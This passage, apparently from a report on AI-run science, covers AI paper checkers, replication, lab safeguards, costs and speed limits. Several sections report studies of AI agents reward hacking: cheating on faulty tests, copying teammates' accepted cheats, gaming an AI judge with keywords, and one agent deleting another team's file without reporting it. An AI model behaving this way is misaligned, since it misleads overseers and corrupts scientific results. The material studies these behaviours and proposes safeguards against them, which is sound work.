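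That is remarkable progress, but recall falls when a paper contains more than one error, as real papers can. The models' stated confidence is also too unreliable to use for deciding which papers can skip human review. The precision test used an earlier model, Codex 5.5, and an expert judged its flags, so there is no matching precision figure for the 99%.

Flags, like positive laboratory results, are often wrong when what they are meant to detect is uncommon. If 10% of papers have a fatal error, and a checker catches 99% of those but also flags 20% of the sound papers, only 35% of its flags are right.

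The benchmark team later ran an AI checker on its 1,000 generated papers. *AIs vs. humans in economics papers* (Cowen, 2026) quotes The Economist's report that none was free of errors and 842 had at least one severe error. The magazine also had the company Refine check 100 papers accepted by top economics journals, using several AI models and a brief human review for serious errors. Refine flagged 4,158 issues, about 42 per paper, but only one paper in ten had a grave error. The Economist warns that the two exercises are not directly comparable. Still, the second shows that a raw count of issues is a poor guide to whether a paper's conclusion is sound.

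An audit of 50,000 astrophysics papers reported 872 major errors found by Claude Opus 5.5. Durrett (2026), in *In defense of astrophysics*, points out that most of the papers got only a shallow screening and that the 872 errors came from 659 papers. An astrophysicist colleague of Durrett's looked at a few papers he knew. The first "error" on the list was a claim that simulations match observations, which he considered perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The AI's correction relied on a calibration that astronomers generally avoid. Durrett concludes that many of the 872 are the AI's mistakes. A few examples can't establish what share of the reported errors are real, but the publishers should have measured this before announcing a total.

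#### Reading the paper or running the code

A twelve-week experiment suggests that checkers do much better when they run code. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes how 35 laboratories operated 936 agents that wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. One laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about four cents each.

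Referees that read only the text found the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because the authors had disclosed the limitation. Such an objection therefore multiplies the odds that a draft is broken by only 11/10, which makes it almost worthless as evidence of a flaw.

Another agent turned 276 objections into scripts and ran them on the original data. Of the 156 major objections, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. The text-only referees could not tell which major objections would overturn the conclusion. In one case, reading the code was enough to find that a program had looked up the answers it was supposed to work out.

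The agents were worse at interpretation. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. Rerunning the analyses would not catch this error, because every number in those abstracts would be confirmed.

### When a false finding reproduces perfectly

Suppose a laboratory reports that a compound slows the growth of breast cancer cells, but another type of cell has contaminated the culture and replaced them. The compound does slow the growth of those other cells, the plate reader records it correctly, and the analysis code has no bugs. An agent that reruns the code gets the published result to the last decimal, and an agent that rebuilds the analysis from the paper's text gets it too. The claim about breast cancer may still be false, and the data file contains no sign of the problem. To find it, someone has to test the identity of the cells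 or repeat the experiment with a fresh culture.

Some of the 936 agents made a digital version of this mistake when they plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself. The saved files contained those failures, so recalculating the curve from them would give the same collapse. Agents that audited headline findings by recomputing them from saved files reproduced every claim they tested.

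At published rates, a successful rerun adds little evidence that a finding will replicate. If half of a field's findings would replicate, which is roughly what the SCORE project found in social science, and 94% reproduce from their code, a successful reproduction raises a finding's chance of replicating from 50% to at most 53% (0.50/0.94). That maximum assumes that every finding that fails to reproduce would also fail to replicate.

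A new analysis of old data sometimes catches errors of interpretation, which can occur even when the code and samples are sound. Rerunning the A-Lab's software on its X-ray patterns with the same candidate structures would have reproduced its claims. Leeman and colleagues found the mistakes by trying other structures against the same patterns.

### Clearing out errors before laboratory work

In experimental science, these checks are probably most useful for deciding which findings to test in the laboratory. If a planned experiment builds on a published result that comes from swapped labels or a miscalculated p-value, an agent may be able to catch the error before anyone orders reagents. If grave errors were as common as Refine found them to be in economics, about five of every 50 findings would be ruled out before testing.

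The same applies to plans that AI systems write. An independent recalculation of the volumes would have caught GPT-5's unit error at Ginkgo before the robots used a plate on it.

A flag should lead to a closer look rather than automatic rejection, since a careless checker could remove more good hypotheses than bad ones. Looking closer takes time, which scientists are already short of. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a survey in which 46% of scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of that time checking its output. Requiring the agent to attach a short script to each objection would help, because a person could run it and see whether the main result changes.

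## Keeping the test independent of the AI that made the claim

A script can settle an objection to an analysis only if it runs on complete data. In a closed loop, one AI system may propose a claim, design the test, discard some wells as outliers and write the conclusion. The experiment still uses real cells, but whether the claim passes then depends on choices made by the AI that proposed it.

Discarding outliers is enough to make an ineffective compound appear to work. Suppose a compound does nothing, and a laboratory compares four treated wells with four untreated ones. If identical wells vary by 17%, as they typically did in GPT-5's experiments at Ginkgo, dropping the lowest treated well and the highest untreated one makes the compound appear to raise the reading by about 12% on average. Each exclusion may look reasonable, because some wells really fail. King's point that nature is not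 adversarial applies to the cells in the wells, but not to the software that decides which wells to exclude.

The A-Lab's errors were accidental misreadings of data. A system that searches for high readings can also find ways to raise the reading without making the claim true.

### How an optimiser can exploit an assay

Say a laboratory wants a compound that switches on a certain gene. Biologists have altered the cells so that they make a green fluorescent protein whenever the gene is active. A plate reader shines blue light on each well and measures the green light that comes back:

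reading = background + light from the protein + light from the compound

The assay assumes that the last term is zero, but some compounds glow by themselves. In this made-up example, an untreated well reads 1,000 units, of which 200 are background. Compound A doubles the gene's activity. Compound B doesn't change the gene's activity but adds 800 units of its own light.

| Measurement | Untreated | Compound A | Compound B |
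|---|---|---|---|
| Green light from the altered cells | 1,000 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Green light from ordinary cells, which lack the fluorescent protein | 200 | 200 | 1,000 |
| RNA from the gene, relative to untreated cells | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The main assay cannot tell the compounds apart. Bayesian optimisation would count B as a success and try similar molecules and higher doses, many of which would glow even more strongly. After a few rounds, the laboratory might have found a good dye but no drug, even though the algorithm had worked as designed. More replicates would not reveal the mistake, because they would give the same reading.

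Either of the other measurements exposes B. Ordinary cells contain no fluorescent protein, so any extra light must come from the compound. A PCR test measures the gene's RNA directly, after the robots have washed the compound away.

It helps to keep one such measurement out of the score the algorithm optimises. If both count towards the score, the algorithm will look for compounds that raise both, possibly for the wrong reasons. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which collects cases of AI systems meeting an objective in unintended ways, advises that new objectives "should remain untrusted even after extensive experimentation".

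### Evidence that AI agents take shortcuts

Language-model agents can take more shortcuts than a simple optimiser because they can often edit files. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) distinguishes general shortcuts, which would work on almost any task, from task-specific ones. An agent that invents a results file or deletes its losing runs is using a general shortcut. A task-specific shortcut exploits how one task is measured, and compound B would be a laboratory example. People can recognise this kind of shortcut only if they know what real progress on the task looks like.

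In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested how cheating spreads between agents. In 17 experiments, 20,111 agents worked on programming problems, each with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, but the instructions forbade writing code just to pass the faulty test. The agents were in a similar position to a scientist whose hypothesis is wrong and who can only succeed by misreporting the result.

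Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% cheated after seeing that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting a cheat did not reliably stop others from cheating. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, which was nearly always labeled "rejected".

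Agents also cheated without an example to copy. When lone agents were told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 that were not told this. A laboratory that tells its agent "any compound above 1,500 units counts as a hit" might create a similar incentive.

AI models differ greatly in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI safety company Gray Swan, reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the rate as 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. One agent that was supposed to free up storage deleted a file another team was still using and did not report it.

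A model's good behaviour on one task may not carry over to another. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's cases where it could see an accepted cheat, but it cheated in 4.1% of Gray Swan's runs (confidence interval 1.2% to 7.8%). Some cheating may also go unnoticed, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats its own counts as lower bounds because its automated monitor can miss cases.

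Even a rate of 0.8% could matter when true claims are rare. In the earlier example of 10,000 AI hypotheses, the first round of tests confirmed 80 true ones. An agent that faked a positive result for 0.8% of the 9,900 false hypotheses would add about 79 false discoveries, almost as many as the true ones. Most chance false positives disappear on retesting, but faked ones may not if the same agent runs the retest.

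These were all computer tasks, so the rates may not apply to laboratories. No study appears to have measured how often AI agents exploit an assay on physical samples. The closest is *OPERA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which had four language models run experiments on simulated optical instruments. One task was to work out an object's shape by projecting patterns of light onto it. The agents saw a performance score but not the true answer, which the researchers used to check whether each rise in the score reflected a real improvement.

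When agents saw only the score, they raised it without a physical improvement in 23.6% to 39.0% of decisions, depending on the task. When they also saw a set of physical checks, such as which depth measurements were unusable, the rate fell to between 0.9% and 1.9%. This suggests that the agents mostly lacked the information to tell whether a higher score meant a better experiment, and were not trying to cheat.

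The checks also helped agents reach and hold the target, which they did in 75.8% of 270 test problems, compared with 33.9% to 60.1% for four other strategies. One of those strategies gave the agent made-up check values unrelated to the experiment. Xu and colleagues later transferred selected protocols to three real instruments, but they measured the misleading decisions only in simulation.

### What each safeguard catches

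Experimenters had ways to protect a test from its designer's hopes long before AI. Each catches different problems:

| Safeguard | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Success criteria registered in advance | Changes to the measure, threshold or exclusion rule after seeing the data | An assay that was misleading from the start |
| Hidden positive and negative controls | Tests that miss real effects or report effects that do not exist | Rare faults, and faults that affect none of the controls |
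| Blinded samples | Exclusions and judgement calls that favour the treated samples | Compound B, which glows whether or not anyone knows its name |
| A different assay | Readings that rise for the wrong reason | Errors that affect both assays, such as a mislabelled bottle |
| Analysis by a separate party | Selective exclusions, faulty statistics and overstated conclusions | Data that the claimant never handed over |
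| Repetition in another laboratory | Invented data, local contamination and faulty instruments | Compound B, if the other laboratory uses the same assay |
| Tamper-evident records | Later changes and deletions | Entries that were false when someone wrote them |

#### Registration

Registration works only if people can verify when it happened. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted* (2026), a paper on self-driving laboratories for microfluidics (the handling of fluids in tiny channels), sets out a strict procedure for testing prediction models on existing data. Before downloading a dataset, researchers record a hash of their protocol, a short code computed from the text that changes if anyone alters it. They set aside all the data from one laboratory, device type or chemistry, look at that data only once, and publish the result whatever it is.

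An AI system could still register 20 plans and report only the one that worked, so the registry has to show every plan, including abandoned ones. *Does the way we write a theory change the program* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, shows its abandoned plans as well as the final one. The researchers abandoned three sealed plans before reading any results, and each time recorded why before starting the next. They sealed the final plan almost two hours before a public service generated the random number that determined the assignment of conditions, so they could not have tailored the analysis to that assignment.

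#### Hidden controls

Someone other than the claimant adds positive controls, which are samples that should produce the effect, and negative controls, which should not. If a system wrongly reports an effect in one of every five inactive samples, ten hidden negative controls have an 89% chance of exposing at least one error. If it does so for one in 50, the chance is only 18%. Even an honestly run assay produces some false positives, so failed controls indicate a problem only if they occur more often than expected.

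*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes an accidental negative control. A test of contract analysis included one case that was impossible to pass honestly, so the agents that scored 47 out of 47 must have obtained the expected answers. The same skill scored 68.1% in a clean environment without tools. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Efroni (2026) deliberately plants opportunities to cheat in computer tasks so that software can detect when an agent takes one.

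A solvent-only control would not expose the problem with compound B, because solvent doesn't glow. A glowing dye known not to affect the gene would show that light alone can register as gene activity in the assay.

#### Blinding and separate analysis

If the software that excludes wells does not know which ones were treated, its exclusions cannot systematically favour the treatment. Blinding an AI agent takes some care, because it may be able to look up a sample's identity in the inventory or the robot's schedule. The planning algorithm also needs to know which compound gave which result before it can choose the next experiment. A laboratory could handle both problems by dividing the work:

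1. The AI system states its claim, a prediction and the result that would count against it.
2. A second party registers the protocol, adds hidden controls and gives every sample a code.
3. The robots run the experiment and send the raw data directly to the second party.
4. Separate software, which sees only the codes, applies the registered exclusion rule and calculates the results.
5. The second party checks the controls, reveals the codes and passes the results to the planning algorithm.

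Another AI system could do the separate analysis, but it should start from the raw data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* also describes an optimiser that got higher marks from an AI judge by filling its explanations with the judge's preferred terms, with no change in the optimiser's accuracy at finding defects. Vaid's AI reviewer read the submitted code itself and caught nearly every cheat.

The analyst should also be a new agent without access to the claimant's earlier successes. In Vaid's experiments, agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%.

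The wording of the conclusion also needs a check. Li proposes reporting every result with both the claim the evidence supports and a stronger claim it doesn't support. For compound B, the supported claim would be "raises green light in this assay" and the unsupported one "activates the gene".

### Records from sample to conclusion

A separate analyst can't notice a missing well without a record that it existed. One way to make tampering with the record detectable is to include in each entry a hash of the previous one. If someone later changes or removes an entry, the hashes after it no longer match. Whoever did it could recalculate those hashes, so an outside party has to keep a copy of the latest one.

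The record also has to describe what physically happened, because a liquid handler may acknowledge a command while a clogged tip leaves the well empty. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes testing whether a reader can follow one sample through every operation and see whether the machine only acknowledged each command, whether there is evidence that it carried out the step, or whether this remains unresolved. *LAP* (2026), a proposed protocol for connecting AI agents to instruments, would make an instrument's task wait until the instrument's software confirms that the sample has arrived.

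Ordinary laboratory records often fall far short of this standard. Penkov and Shen (2026), in *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook*, audited a materials laboratory's notebook, which both people and language-model agents used. In six studies that people had recorded, they compared 26 stored numbers with the values that software extracts from the attached files. Thirteen matched, four differed and nine had no counterpart in the files. One coating was listed as 319.4 metres thick. In another study, the recorded hardness was 14.1 gigapascals, but the file gave 8.97, and Penkov and Shen could not explain the difference from the database alone. The agents were better than people at naming their source files, but they did so in free text and left the fields for results empty.

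Penkov and Shen then rebuilt the notebook to link every stored number either to its source file and the version of the software that extracted it, or to the formula behind it. An automated check reruns the extraction and flags any number that no longer matches. In two later studies recorded by agents, every stored value passed the check. This is a working system, but its log does not keep the old number when someone overwrites it.

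In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose a system that would link each proposed action to the safety decision, the command and the machine's response, so that an auditor could distinguish a bad proposal from a broken device. So far they have built the control software and a log of commands and device messages. The linked record and the automatic safety checks are still proposals, and they have not yet run experiments to validate the design on hardware.

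The existing log only adds entries in normal use, but someone with administrator access could rewrite it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it still needs tamper-evident storage. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science*, a roadmap published in July 2026, lists signed, unchangeable records as a research priority and recommends checking an agent's high-consequence actions against measurements that the agent does not control. For compound B, a separate team could measure the gene's RNA, since even a perfect log of the green light would not reveal the mistake.

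## The cost, speed and waiting time of experimental checks

Every check against a misleading result uses plate wells, machine time or a second team's time. Whether a laboratory can run such checks on most of its claims depends on their cost and how long they take. Automation reduces some of these costs and delays much more than others.

### What one check costs

A laboratory pays for equipment, maintenance, staff, reagents and failed runs. The first three hardly depend on how many experiments it runs. If they cost *F* a year, the laboratory starts *n* experiments a year, each one uses reagents and plastics worth *v*, and a share *q* of them give a usable result, then

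cost per usable result = (*F*/*n* + *v*)/*q*

In Nature's *Inside the ‘self-driving’ lab revolution* (2026), Ross King estimates that his group's next robot, Genesis, will cost £1 million to build, about the same as Adam or Eve. If it lasts five years, that is roughly £550 a day. This adds about 5 pence to each measurement if Genesis makes the 10,000 mass-spectrometry measurements a day that King plans, but £5.50 if it makes only 100. King admits that a student would probably have been cheaper than Eve, but he expects Genesis eventually to be at least ten times cheaper than human labour, which will be true only if it is used heavily.

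Staff can still cost more than the machines. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes a $1 million automated setup in California for studying cattle gut microbes. One automation engineer and one microbiologist run it. Spread over five years, the equipment costs $200,000 a year. Assuming each employee costs $150,000 a year, the two together cost $300,000 a year.

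Cloud laboratories turn all of this into a price. Ginkgo Cloud Lab, the remote service of the company that worked with OpenAI on protein synthesis, lists these among its protocols:

| Service | Price | Turnaround |
|---|---|---|
| Check whether a cell-free mixture makes a given protein | $39 per sample | 5–10 days |
| Make a protein without cells, purify it and measure the amount | $159 per sample | 8–12 days |
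| Make a protein in living bacteria and purify it | $199 per sample | Up to 3 weeks |
| Set up a mass-spectrometry method for a new molecule | $799 per molecule | 2–3 weeks |

These prices are far below the $52,574 that Roper and colleagues quote for manual replication, and most are also below their projected $278 per statement for Eve. But they are prices for measurements, and checking a claim usually takes many measurements. To detect a 10% difference between two mixtures at the noise level of GPT-5's experiments, a customer would need about 45 wells of each. If every well counted as a sample, the cheapest service would charge about $3,500.

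*Ginkgo Cloud Lab*, a set of notes by a prospective customer, reports a quote from Ginkgo's pricing assistant for engineering and testing 96 yeast variants. The quote includes about $1,150 for consumables, $840 for instrument time, and $350 for quality control and data delivery. The total comes to about $24 per variant, about half of it for consumables.

In Sequoia Capital's *How Autonomous Labs Will Transform Scientific Research*, Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, argues that automation turns a budget that is 95% overhead (people, space and equipment) into one that is 90% reagents, and so provides ten times as much data per dollar. A tenfold gain is possible if reagents are 5% of the cost, because removing all the overhead would then make an experiment 20 times cheaper. In the yeast quote, however, removing everything except consumables would only halve the price. Once overhead is low,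 further savings have to come from cheaper reagents or smaller volumes.

Smith and colleagues also write that reagents and consumables, rather than personnel, dominate costs in autonomous laboratories. This is hard to believe of their own project. The rival group's mixture cost $1,676 per litre. At that rate, a 20-microlitre reaction contains about 3 cents' worth of ingredients, and 580 full plates contain about $7,500 worth. Plastic plates, pipette tips and leftover reagent would raise that figure a lot, but the paper has more than 40 authors from Ginkgo alone. The claim may be true of the cost of running one more plate in an existing laboratory, but they publish no accounts that would settle it.

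Using a language model to plan experiments also costs money. *La Agente Óptima* reports a five-day chemistry campaign in which an AI agent raised the yield of a reaction from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments. The model's computing costs were substantial, but the campaign still cost less than one that people had directed and used much less starting material.

### Where the time goes

The experiment itself is only one stage of a cycle, and often a short one.

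| Stage | Example | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | People spent 34.7 hours on 160 catalysis experiments, about 13 minutes each | A faster planner |
| Ordering materials | Reagents that GPT-5 suggested became available one or two rounds later | Larger stocks, faster suppliers |
| Queueing | Plates at Ginkgo sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20 | Spare machines |
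| Handling | Robots dispense, seal and move plates | Faster or additional robots |
| Incubation | 20 hours for most of GPT-5's mixtures, typically four days for Adam's yeast | Often nothing |
| Measurement | About a minute for the angle at which a droplet meets a surface, years for some stability tests | A quicker substitute measurement |
| Repair | A jammed rack stops the A-Lab at night | Remote control, self-repair |

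Queueing is the stage where saving money and saving time conflict. For a single machine whose jobs arrive at random and vary randomly in length, a standard result gives

average wait = [*ρ*/(1 − *ρ*)] × average job time

where *ρ* is the share of time that the machine is busy. At 50% the average wait equals one job. At 90% it equals nine jobs, so a plate that needs ten minutes in a reader waits an hour and a half. Low costs require busy machines and short waits require idle ones. Schedulers that know the jobs in advance do better than this formula, but they cannot remove the conflict.

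Reported speeds rarely account for any of this. Scientific American says the A-Lab is about 100 times as fast as a human researcher, without explaining what was compared. Zhang and colleagues recommend that throughput reports give the length of a batch, the number of machines working in parallel, and the cost of failed attempts and retries. It would also help to include the time until people agree on the result. The A-Lab's robots made their first set of compounds in 17 days, but the correction that identified most of them came out more than two years later.

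### Amdahl's law

The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a computation helps only as much as that part contributes to the total. The same is true of experiments. Suppose a cycle takes time *T*, and a share *f* of it becomes *k* times as fast. The remainder still takes (1 − *f*)*T*, and the faster part takes *fT*/*k*. Dividing the old time by the new one gives

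speed-up = 1 / (1 − *f* + *f*/*k*)

If planning takes 30% of a cycle and becomes instant, *f*/*k* is zero and the speed-up is 1/0.7, or about 1.43. If planning becomes only ten times as fast, the speed-up is 1.37. An AI that plans a thousand times faster than a person therefore makes a laboratory barely faster than one that plans ten times faster does, unless its plans are better and the laboratory needs fewer cycles.

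In the six main rounds of GPT-5's protein study, each round needed the previous round's results, so the 20-hour incubations had to run one after another. Together they took 120 hours, or five days, which was less than 3% of the six-month project. Halving the incubation time would have saved two and a half days. Retesting in tubes and growing bacteria for the lysate also took unavoidable time, so the biological minimum was perhaps a week or two, and people could in principle have reduced the rest.

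Smith and colleagues do not break down the six months, but fixing the reagents, buying new ingredients and improving the DNA and lysate between rounds must have taken some of that time. The last three rounds took only two months, although they used 238 plates, almost as many as the 242 in the first three. The team was processing about twice as many plates a day by then, probably because it had fixed many of the early problems. Even so, three 20-hour incubations account for only about 4% of two months.

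A faster language model would hardly have shortened the project. If GPT-5 had taken a full day to produce each round's designs (a made-up figure), producing them instantly would have cut six days from about 180, or roughly 3%.

Ginkgo Cloud Lab's price list shows a similar gap. Kelly told Scientific American that scientists can start an experiment in the evening and have data the next morning, but the listed turnaround for the simplest protein check is five to ten days. A 20-hour incubation would take up 8% to 17% of that time. The delay matters little to a customer who orders 1,000 samples once, but an AI scientist that ordered ten rounds in sequence, choosing each from the last result, would wait 50 to 100 days. Such delays are a good reason to run fewer and larger rounds, as GPT-5 did, even though this means running many experiments that earlier results might have ruled out.

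### What people still do, and why machines stop

At the A-Lab, a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty powder container halts the work, and the robots cannot always restart it. Scientific American describes how an alert then wakes a graduate student, who logs in from bed, checks the laboratory's cameras and tries to fix the fault. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one instrument so that the robots could press its start button.

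Much of the remaining human work is preparation. OpenAI acknowledges that its project with Ginkgo needed human oversight for reagent handling and improving the protocols. In the chemistry campaign that *La Agente Óptima* describes, the software would not start until an on-site technician had certified that every vial was in the right place.

*AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか*, a 2026 Japanese essay series on biologists' working lives, reports that researchers at the institute RIKEN use the word "care" for work such as writing procedures, restocking, maintenance and troubleshooting. The researchers warn that more automation can leave people fully occupied with looking after robots. Their group aims to demonstrate, in a single room by March 2028, a laboratory that monitors its own stocks and repairs minor faults. The Institute of Science Tokyo opened a laboratory in April 2026 with ten robots and no resident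 staff. The series points out that reagents run out there too, and that probably no one notices until someone arrives the next morning.

Nobody seems to publish how often automated laboratories stop, perhaps partly because few laboratories of any kind measure it. R&D World cites a 2025 survey in which 56% of laboratories tracked the use of their equipment by hand, 30% monitored it in real time, and 14% had no system. It also cites an analysis which found that scientists spend 15–25% of their time moving data between systems by hand. Removing a delay of that size would make the work 1.2 to 1.3 times as fast.

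Stops are likely to be common in runs with many steps. If a run has 50 steps and each works 99% of the time, the whole run succeeds only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). Raising each step to 99.9% brings this to 95%. If nobody is in the lab between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., a fault at a random time in that period stops the run for an average of seven and a half hours before someone arrives, even if the repair takes two minutes.

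Remote control could remove most of that wait. Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions*, had people steer a robot arm with a 3D mouse while watching through a camera on its wrist. They staged three faults: a transfer that stopped halfway, a missing vial holder, and a dropped vial that the operator had to pick up at an angle. Operators tended to finish sooner when separate keys controlled the arm's tilt than when one knob controlled every movement. The study was small and did not measure how much working time remote repair would save a real laboratory.

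#### Failures that stop nothing

The most expensive failures are those that go unnoticed. A dropped vial wastes one run, but a clogged tip or an instrument that has drifted out of calibration produces a plausible but wrong number, which the planning algorithm then uses to choose the next experiments. *AEGIS* (2026), which describes software for checking liquid-handling robots, warns that such errors compound as the model updates on them. If the laboratory discovers the fault four rounds later, it may have to repeat all four.

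Yang and colleagues add that a person at the bench might notice a leak or an odd colour and correct the problem on the spot, while a remote scientist sees only logs and a few sensor readings. AI agents also cause some failures by choosing mixtures that the equipment cannot handle. According to *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (2026), a review of work on materials such as gels, autonomous operation fails more often because a mixture separates, sets too early or clogs the dispenser than because the optimiser is slightly too weak.

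### Delays that come from the thing studied

Better engineering can shorten planning, ordering, queueing, handling and repair, but it usually cannot make the cells, animals, materials or patients respond sooner. Yeast in a rich medium divides roughly every hour and a half, while many human cells need about a day. An experiment that follows ten divisions therefore takes less than a day in yeast and more than a week in human cells. A study of whether a drug extends the life of mice takes two to three years because mice live that long.

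Canty, Bennett and colleagues note in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that making and purifying a material can take hours, while measuring it takes anywhere from seconds for a spectrum to years for its stability in air. An algorithm that waited for the stability result would make one decision every few years, so the algorithm has to propose several rounds of experiments without that result or use a faster substitute.

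Heat can shorten some tests by speeding up the process being tested. As a rule of thumb, a chemical reaction goes about twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. A material that would take ten years to degrade at 25 °C should then take about seven and a half months at 65 °C, since four doublings make the reaction 16 times as fast. This works only if the same reaction causes the damage at both temperatures. A plastic that softens at 60 °C would fail the hot test for a reason that never arises in normal use.

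Another option is a proxy, a quick measurement that correlates with the slow one. Hur and Lee, for example, propose using a fast X-ray scan, the metal's composition and a calculation to estimate how much of each crystal structure a metal part contains, which would reduce the need for slow electron microscopy. Canty and colleagues caution that proxies can work poorly in the search for new materials, where candidates lie outside the range in which anyone has tested the correlation. Researchers have to keep making the slow measurement on some samples to know whether the proxy still works.

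#### Rentosertib

Delays are longest and proxies are riskiest in medicine. The early trial of rentosertib, the AI-designed lung drug, measured breathing after 12 weeks, but patients and doctors want to know what happens to the lungs over years. The Phase 3 trial, which began in September 2026, will treat each patient for a year. Insilico Medicine reports that the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well.

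Some of that time could be cut, though a better drug-designing AI would not shorten the trial. The 47 centres have to recruit about seven patients each. If each found one suitable patient every two months, recruitment would take about 14 months, and doubling the number of centres would halve that. Faster data checking and regulatory review would also help. But the last patient to join would still need a year of treatment. Even if everything else took no time, the wait would fall from three or four years to one, so Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to a factor of three or four.

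Adding patients shortens trials that wait for rare events, because a larger group produces those events sooner. If a trial has to observe 100 heart attacks and 1% of its patients have one each year, it takes about a year with 10,000 patients and about two years with 5,000. When a trial has to observe a slow change in each person, such as lung scarring, adding patients makes the result more precise but doesn't shorten the trial.

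### Will investment make checks faster?

Governments and investors are funding a lot of new capacity. IFP complained in August 2025 that the United States had fallen behind Canada, where it says public and private investment in self-driving laboratories exceeds $500 million. IQ Capital's *Self-driving labs = infrastructure, not just intelligence*, an investor's essay from February 2026, lists more recent British and private funding.

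| Programme | Amount | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceleration Consortium, Canada | Can$200 million | Operates 50 robots across several laboratories and universities | Nature |
| Ginkgo system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, US | $47 million | Opened in December 2025 | Scientific American |
| CHIPS R&D programme for semiconductor materials, US | $100 million | In existence by August 2025 | IFP |
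| ARPA-E programme for catalysts, US | $40 million | In existence by August 2025 | IFP |
| Programme for the US Department of Energy's national laboratories | $80 million | IFP's proposal of August 2025 | IFP |
| ARIA's AI Scientist programme, UK | £6 million | Funds 12 projects | IQ Capital |
| Institute of Science Tokyo, Japan | Not reported | Ten robots in operation, about 2,000 planned by 2040 | *AIはバイオ研究者の生き方をどう変えるか* |
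| Periodic Labs, private | $300 million | First funding round complete | IQ Capital |
| Lila Sciences, private | $235 million | Funding raised for "AI Science Factories" | IQ Capital |
| Nvidia and Eli Lilly, private | Up to $1 billion over five years | Announced in 2026 | Scientific American |

The Pacific Northwest system belongs to the Genesis Mission, a federal programme with hundreds of millions of dollars in awards. The programme is unrelated to King's robot, which is also called Genesis. The amounts in the table are not comparable because some cover only robots, while others also cover computing, staff or research grants.

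Spending has already made it possible to run some kinds of experiment in very large numbers. According to Scientific American, the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week, using robots that treat cells in 1,536-well plates and photograph them. Kelly thinks laboratory automation is about where Waymo's self-driving cars were five years ago, which would imply rapid growth soon. Faster results may also change which questions researchers ask, since Ceder finds that they lose interest in an idea if they have to wait three months for the result.

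Recursion's experiments, though, all have much the same form. Many others are hard to standardise because the written procedure leaves out what a skilled person does. A protocol for detaching cells from a dish may specify three to five minutes, but the person doing it watches through a microscope and stops when the cells round up. The same Japanese essay cites a 2010 study in which mice lifted by the tail stayed anxious, while mice scooped up or carried in a tunnel soon became calm. A protocol that doesn't specify how to take the mouse out of its cage omits something that changes the result. King doubts that a robot arm could catch a mouse in the corner of a cage.

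A robot can be slower and less consistent than a person when it follows a procedure written for people. The essay mentions a pipetting protocol that took a robot twice as long as a person, with up to three times the variation. In *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, Helleckes, Putz and colleagues expect people to keep overseeing the growing of cells on an industrial scale, because the biology is complex, regulators have safety requirements, and a process has to work in both small and large vessels.

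Andrew Beam, the chief technology officer of Lila Sciences, doubts that throughput is the main constraint. He told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are "intelligence-limited". Beam's company sells AI for scientific reasoning and Kelly's sells robots, so each has a commercial reason to see the bottleneck where he does. Beam is probably right that more cell images would not have produced most of the great discoveries, but testing even a brilliant hypothesis about lung disease still means waiting for results from patients.

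Whether automation spreads beyond standard assays depends largely on the cost of setting up each new one. If setting up an experiment on robots costs *A*, and each run costs *m* by hand and *a* on robots, automation saves money only after *A*/(*m* − *a*) runs. With a setup cost of $50,000, a manual cost of $200 and an automated cost of $40, that is about 313 runs. A drug company screening compounds passes that number in a morning, but a biologist who changes the question after ten runs never recovers the setup cost. If AI agents could write and debug robot protocols themselves, *A* might fall far enough for automation to save the biologist money too, but in the GPT-5 study Ginkgo's staff still wrote every protocol.

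## Using laboratory results to train AI and to decide what to delegate

When a laboratory can run thousands of experiments, researchers can use the results to train an AI system as well as to check individual claims. They can also track how often the system was right and use that record to decide which of its decisions people can accept without a check.

### How an experimental result becomes a reward

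In reinforcement learning, a model makes several attempts at a task, each attempt gets a score (the reward), and software adjusts the model so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Many versions compare a group of attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (*r* − *m*)/*s*

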